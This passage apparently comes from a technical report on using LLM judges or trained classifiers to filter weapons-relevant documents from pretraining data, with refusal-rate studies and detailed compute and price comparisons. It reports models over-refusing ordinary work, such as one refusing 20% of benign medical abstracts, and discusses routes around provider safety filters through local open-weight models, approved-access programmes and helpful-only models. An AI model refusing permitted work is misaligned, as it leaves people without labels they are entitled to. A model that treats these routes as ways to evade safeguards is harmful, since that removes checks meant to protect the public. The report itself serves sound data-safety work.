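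*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested older models on 512 scientific questions, of which 86% concerned controlled substances, 9% chemicals for recycling plastic, and 5% hazardous industrial substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and a Mistral model none. But the models had to supply the chemistry themselves, and some questions were about how to make a drug more potent, so some refusals were probably correct. A judge is given the information in the document and only has to produce a verdict. The results are therefore better evidence of how much developers differ than of how often any of these models would refuse to label a paper.

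*RefusalBench* found an even wider range among 2026 models, with refusal rates from under 1% to about 95% on identical prompts asking for help with protein design. Models refused more often when the target protein was riskier. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest rates, 0.6%, but it refused about 7% of the Swiss requests. A model's refusal rate on one subject therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another.

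The closest test to document labelling is probably PubMedQA, one of the medical benchmarks that Okonkwo and colleagues used. The model answers a question about a medical paper with "yes", "no" or "maybe", using only the paper's abstract. Claude Fable 5 refused 200 of the 1,000 questions, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. Fable 5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models (65.0%) when refusals were counted as wrong answers, and the highest (81.3%) when they were left out.

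Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's biology filter caused the refusals. If it did, the refusal rate on ordinary medical abstracts has probably fallen since their July test, because Anthropic updated the filter in August.

### What a developer can do

The simplest option is to count each refusal as a flag and send the document to a person. In the example above, experts would read 80 documents and find 30 hazardous ones, which is a very good use of their time. This stops working if the judge refuses too often. Fable 5 refused 20% of the time on PubMedQA, and at that rate experts would have to read 15,000 documents from a 75,000-document sample.

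The developer could instead have experts read a random sample of the refused documents, then either keep or remove all the rest. If 37.5% are hazardous, as in the example, removing them all is better when a miss is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

A refusal is stronger evidence of hazardous content from some judges than from others. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. A model that refuses nearly everything would have a difference close to zero, and its refusals would barely help distinguish hazardous documents from harmless ones. Developers should therefore measure refusal rates separately for hazardous and harmless documents, which requires experts to label the refused documents too.

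Developers who run open-weight models on their own computers avoid the provider's filter and can keep sensitive documents there. The models can still refuse because of their training, as the Swiss results for Llama and GPT-OSS show. Qwen3 refused nothing in that test, but a model that always answers can still judge inaccurately. A developer has to compare candidates on both refusals and accuracy, using documents from the collection.

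Models built for classification should refuse less, because their purpose is to process harmful text. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists offline labelling among the intended uses of its policy-following model, which it describes as fitting on a single high-end graphics processor. However, the model comes from the same gpt-oss family as GPT-OSS 20B, which refused up to 14.7% of the Swiss requests, so developers should still count refusals.

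Approved access is another option for developers who need a provider's strongest models. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic says that it gives some users models whose output its classifiers don't restrict, after manually checking each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. It now also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to the same programme for that model's advanced capabilities.

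These programmes may not suit someone who filters training data. The Life Sciences programme is for biologists, and its looser safeguards may not help with nuclear or radiological documents. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict the use of Claude to help develop competing AI models, so a company cleaning data for its own language model may need permission for that too. Approval changes the provider's filter, but the model may still refuse because of its training.

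A laboratory that trains its own models can use a helpful-only version as the judge, which outside developers generally can't get. Chen and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write their harmful test documents, but they don't say which version served as their prompted judge. A helpful-only model should remove most refusals, but it would also answer dangerous questions from anyone who gained access to it, so the laboratory has to restrict access and log its use.

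## What does a judge cost beside a trained classifier?

In the most thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance*, the prompted judge needed roughly 300 times as much computation per document as the trained classifier. O'Brien and colleagues measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs.

| Job | Operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B "distillation" | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
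| Llama 3.3 70B writing synthetic training documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Classifier reading flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Classifier reading flagged documents in the scientific mixture | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

The total is 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² operations that it took to train one of their language models.

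O'Brien and colleagues don't define the "distillation" row, but it is almost certainly the labelling pass, since distillation usually means training a small model on a large model's output, and they used Llama's labels that way. Dividing the row by the 74,865 documents that Llama labelled gives about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per document. The classifier read 8.42% of 410 million documents, or about 34.5 million, at about 2.0 × 10¹² operations each. Llama therefore used about 296 times as many operations per document as the classifier.

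The size of the models explains most of this. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read one token, so Llama, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 175 times as many operations per token as ModernBERT-Large, which has about 400 million. The same rule implies that Llama read about 4,200 tokens per document and the classifier about 2,500. The difference of about 1,700 tokens is presumably the rubric, which only the judge has to read with every document.

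The ratio could be too high because the distillation row may include Llama's keyword extraction from 15,231 papers, which has no row of its own in the table. If it does, and the papers averaged 8,000 tokens, the ratio would be closer to 180.

Counting operations also understates the computing resources used to run the classifier. The whole filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. Training a language model took about 15,632 processor-hours. Filtering therefore took 18% as much processor time as training, but under 1% as many operations. Most of the processors' capacity probably went unused while other parts of the system searched for keywords and loaded text.

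### Reading the whole collection

The pretraining collection has about 500 billion tokens. For Llama to read it once would take

2 × 70 billion × 500 billion = 7 × 10²² operations

Processing the documents alone would take 2.2 times the computation used to train the language model. Adding a 1,500-token rubric to each prompt would more than double that, because the average document has only about 1,200 tokens. Repeated 410 million times, the rubric adds 615 billion tokens and 8.6 × 10²² operations, which brings the total to about five times the training computation.

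Judging only the documents that the keyword list flagged would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or 65% of the compute used for training. This is still far more than O'Brien and colleagues used for the entire filter, so a judge could label a sample for them but not replace the classifier.

These percentages are high partly because the model they trained was small, with 6.9 billion parameters. Judging a collection takes the same number of operations whatever the size of the model being trained. Training a model 100 times larger on the same collection would take about 100 times as many operations, so judging that took five times as many operations as training would take only about 5% as many. A frontier developer can therefore afford a much larger judge than a research group can for the same share of its budget. Even so, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to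 run on their whole collection.

### What changes the bill

Caching removes most of the computation needed to process the rubric. When a language model reads a prompt, the values it computes for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt starts with exactly the same rubric, the server can store the rubric's values once and reuse them for each new document. A developer who shuffles the criteria between runs to average out order effects needs a stored copy for each order.

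Providers charge much less when a call reuses stored text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists this charge as 5% of the normal input price for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour, which is trivial when thousands of calls share one rubric.

Caching can also make it cheaper to ask about each criterion in a separate call. If the document comes before the criterion, the server can store the document instead. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, ten calls would then cost about 1.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as much as reading the document once, instead of ten times as much. The first call has to finish before the others can use the stored text.

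Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a 50% discount on batch processing, in which the developer submits a large set of calls and waits while the provider works through them. The discount lowers the price but not the amount of computation. Batch processing suits filtering well because nobody is waiting for the verdict on any particular document.

Smaller models and models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less computation. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has 117 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion for each token. Reading the 500 billion tokens with it would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 16% of the training computation in *Deep Ignorance*, not counting the rubric. The 20b version activates 3.6 billion, which would lower the share to about 11%.

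Reasoning before the verdict raises the cost again, because providers charge for each token of reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input for all their current models priced below, so 500 tokens of reasoning cost as much as reading a 2,500-token document. Running the judge three times for a majority vote triples the cost of reading the documents, unless they are cached too.

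### The price in dollars

The next table uses list prices from late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the mid-sized model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is the frontier model, at $10 and $50. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna share a column because they have the same prices, $0.10 and $0.50.

The sample has 100,000 documents of 2,500 tokens each. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is this long, and the flagged documents in *Deep Ignorance* are about the same length. The full collection has 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens. Every call includes a 1,500-token rubric and returns a 10-token answer.

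| | Haiku 5.5 or Luna | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample of 100,000** | | | |
| Standard price | $41 | $810 | $4,050 |
| Batch | $20 | $405 | $2,025 |
| Batch, cached rubric | $14 | $263 | $1,350 |
| Batch, cached rubric, 500 tokens of reasoning | $26 | $513 | $2,600 |
| **Full collection** | | | |
| Standard price | $114,000 | $2.3 million | $11.4 million |
| Batch | $57,000 | $1.1 million | $5.7 million |
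| Batch, cached rubric | $29,000 | $551,000 | $2.9 million |
| Batch, cached rubric, 500 tokens of reasoning | $80,000 | $1.6 million | $8.0 million |

When a developer judges only a sample of documents, the choice of model hardly affects the budget. Even the frontier model costs less than a few weeks of a specialist's time, so the developer should pick the judge that agrees best with experts.

Even the cheapest Sonnet 5.5 pass over the full collection would cost more than the $476,000 computing contract under which O'Brien and colleagues ran all of their pretraining. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, one of their training runs cost about $39,000 and the classifier's filtering run about $7,200. A Haiku or Luna pass at $29,000 is about four times as expensive as the classifier, a far smaller gap than the ratio of 300 suggests, because small models are cheap and the filtering run was inefficient.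 This comparison assumes that a small model is accurate enough, which nobody has tested on weapons-relevant documents.

The Astra figures that assume no reasoning are probably too low, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to maximum, and none that turns reasoning off. The cached prices are also a best case, because calls in a batch may run too far apart to reuse the stored rubric. If no call reused it, the bill would be close to the batch price without caching.

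Long documents can cost disproportionately more to judge, because Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research PDF takes about 125,000 tokens, but splitting it into two parts would keep each call at the lower rate. Experts also have to read the documents that the judge refuses to assess, which adds to the cost.

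Any of these prices could soon be out of date. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%*, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens in July 2026. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10. With the same discounts, a pass over the full collection that cost $290,000 in early July would now cost about $29,000 on GPT-6 Luna.

### Labels and changes to the rules

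Expert labels can easily cost more than computation. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs 12 minutes per document, each label costs $20. Sonnet 5.5 labels a document for about a quarter of a cent, roughly 1/7,600 as much. A prompted judge and a trained classifier both need a few hundred expert labels for testing, at perhaps $10,000, but a classifier trained on expert labels needs many more.

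OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons from a policy, and suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worthwhile for more complex risks. At $20 each, 20,000 expert labels would cost $400,000. O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of this expense because WMDP's developers had already sorted the papers. No comparable public collection covers radiological or nuclear texts.

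OpenAI also recommends policy-following models for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle poorly, which seems to conflict with its other advice. The two recommendations are consistent if the choice depends mainly on the supply of labels. A subtle boundary is hard to learn from a few hundred examples, so a judge with written criteria has the advantage. With tens of thousands of good examples, a classifier can learn distinctions that nobody managed to write down. CBRN filtering usually starts with few labels, which favours the judge, but it is complex enough that a developer with a large budget might do better with a classifier.

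A developer who trains such a classifier may also have to host it, because OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models on their own examples and no longer accepts new users. ModernBERT is small enough that hosting it is not much of an obstacle. Training it took about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around three hours on one H100 at the speed O'Brien and colleagues recorded when training their language models.

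Changing the criteria costs more with a classifier trained on expert labels than with a judge. If a developer decides that gene therapy is acceptable, for example, specialists may have to reread every training example near the new boundary. Rereading a tenth of 20,000 examples would cost $40,000. With a judge, the developer edits the rubric and checks it against a small test set, whose labels experts still have to revise. Rerunning Sonnet 5.5 on the 100,000-document sample then costs $263.

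OpenAI gives the same reason for using Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-following model, to check its chatbots' output. OpenAI can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it launches new models under strict policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation. As of October 2025, safety reasoning had accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches. That share isn't comparable to the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance* because it covers live conversations, not training data. But it shows that a policy-following judge can take a large share of a company's compute even when small classifiers first select what it reads, as they do for biology at OpenAI.

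### Where each option becomes cheaper

A developer who needs labels for 100,000 documents should nearly always use a judge, because training a classifier requires about that many labels. For a larger collection, the choice depends on the collection's size and on how many times the developer expects to change the rubric and start again.

The estimates below compare Sonnet 5.5, with batch processing and a cached rubric, to two classifiers. The first is trained on 100,000 labels produced by Sonnet 5.5. It costs $5,000 in engineering time to set up, plus $270 for labels and training each time the rubric changes. The second is trained on 20,000 expert labels at a cost of $400,000, plus $40,000 each time the rubric changes. Both classifiers cost $0.0002 per document to run, the rate implied by the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance*. All the estimates assume documents of 2,500 tokens.

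| Times the developer judges the whole collection | Classifier trained on the judge's labels is cheaper above | Classifier trained on expert labels is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 million documents | 166 million documents |
| 5 | 530,000 documents | 46 million documents |
| 20 | 215,000 documents | 24 million documents |

Changing the rubric is cheap while the developer is working on a sample, but once the judge has read the whole collection, each change means paying for it to read everything again. For 410 million documents, that would cost $551,000 per change with Sonnet 5.5, compared with about $7,500 to relabel a sample, retrain the classifier and run it again. A developer should therefore settle the rubric on a sample before starting a full pass.

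The smallest hosted models, Haiku 5.5 and Luna, cost about $0.00014 per document, less than the classifier's estimated $0.0002, so on these figures a small judge would be cheaper however large the collection. But if the classifier ran as efficiently as O'Brien and colleagues' did in training, ModernBERT could process about a million documents per H100-hour, for about $2.50. It would then become cheaper than the small judge at around 40 million documents on a single pass, and at fewer if the rubric changed. Most research collections for pretraining are larger than that, but collections of scientific papers on one subject are usually smaller.

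The usual compromise is to have the judge label a sample, then train a small model on those labels to scan the rest. In the example, this would cost about $12,500 for 410 million documents, including $5,000 for setup, or 2% of the price of judging them all with Sonnet 5.5. O'Brien and colleagues combined the judge's labels with expert ones, which is safer than relying on the judge alone.

A developer can also run a small, high-recall classifier first and have the larger model read only the documents it selects, as OpenAI does for biology. Having a judge read the 34.5 million documents flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list would cost about $4,700 with Haiku or Luna, $91,000 with Sonnet 5.5 and $466,000 with Astra.
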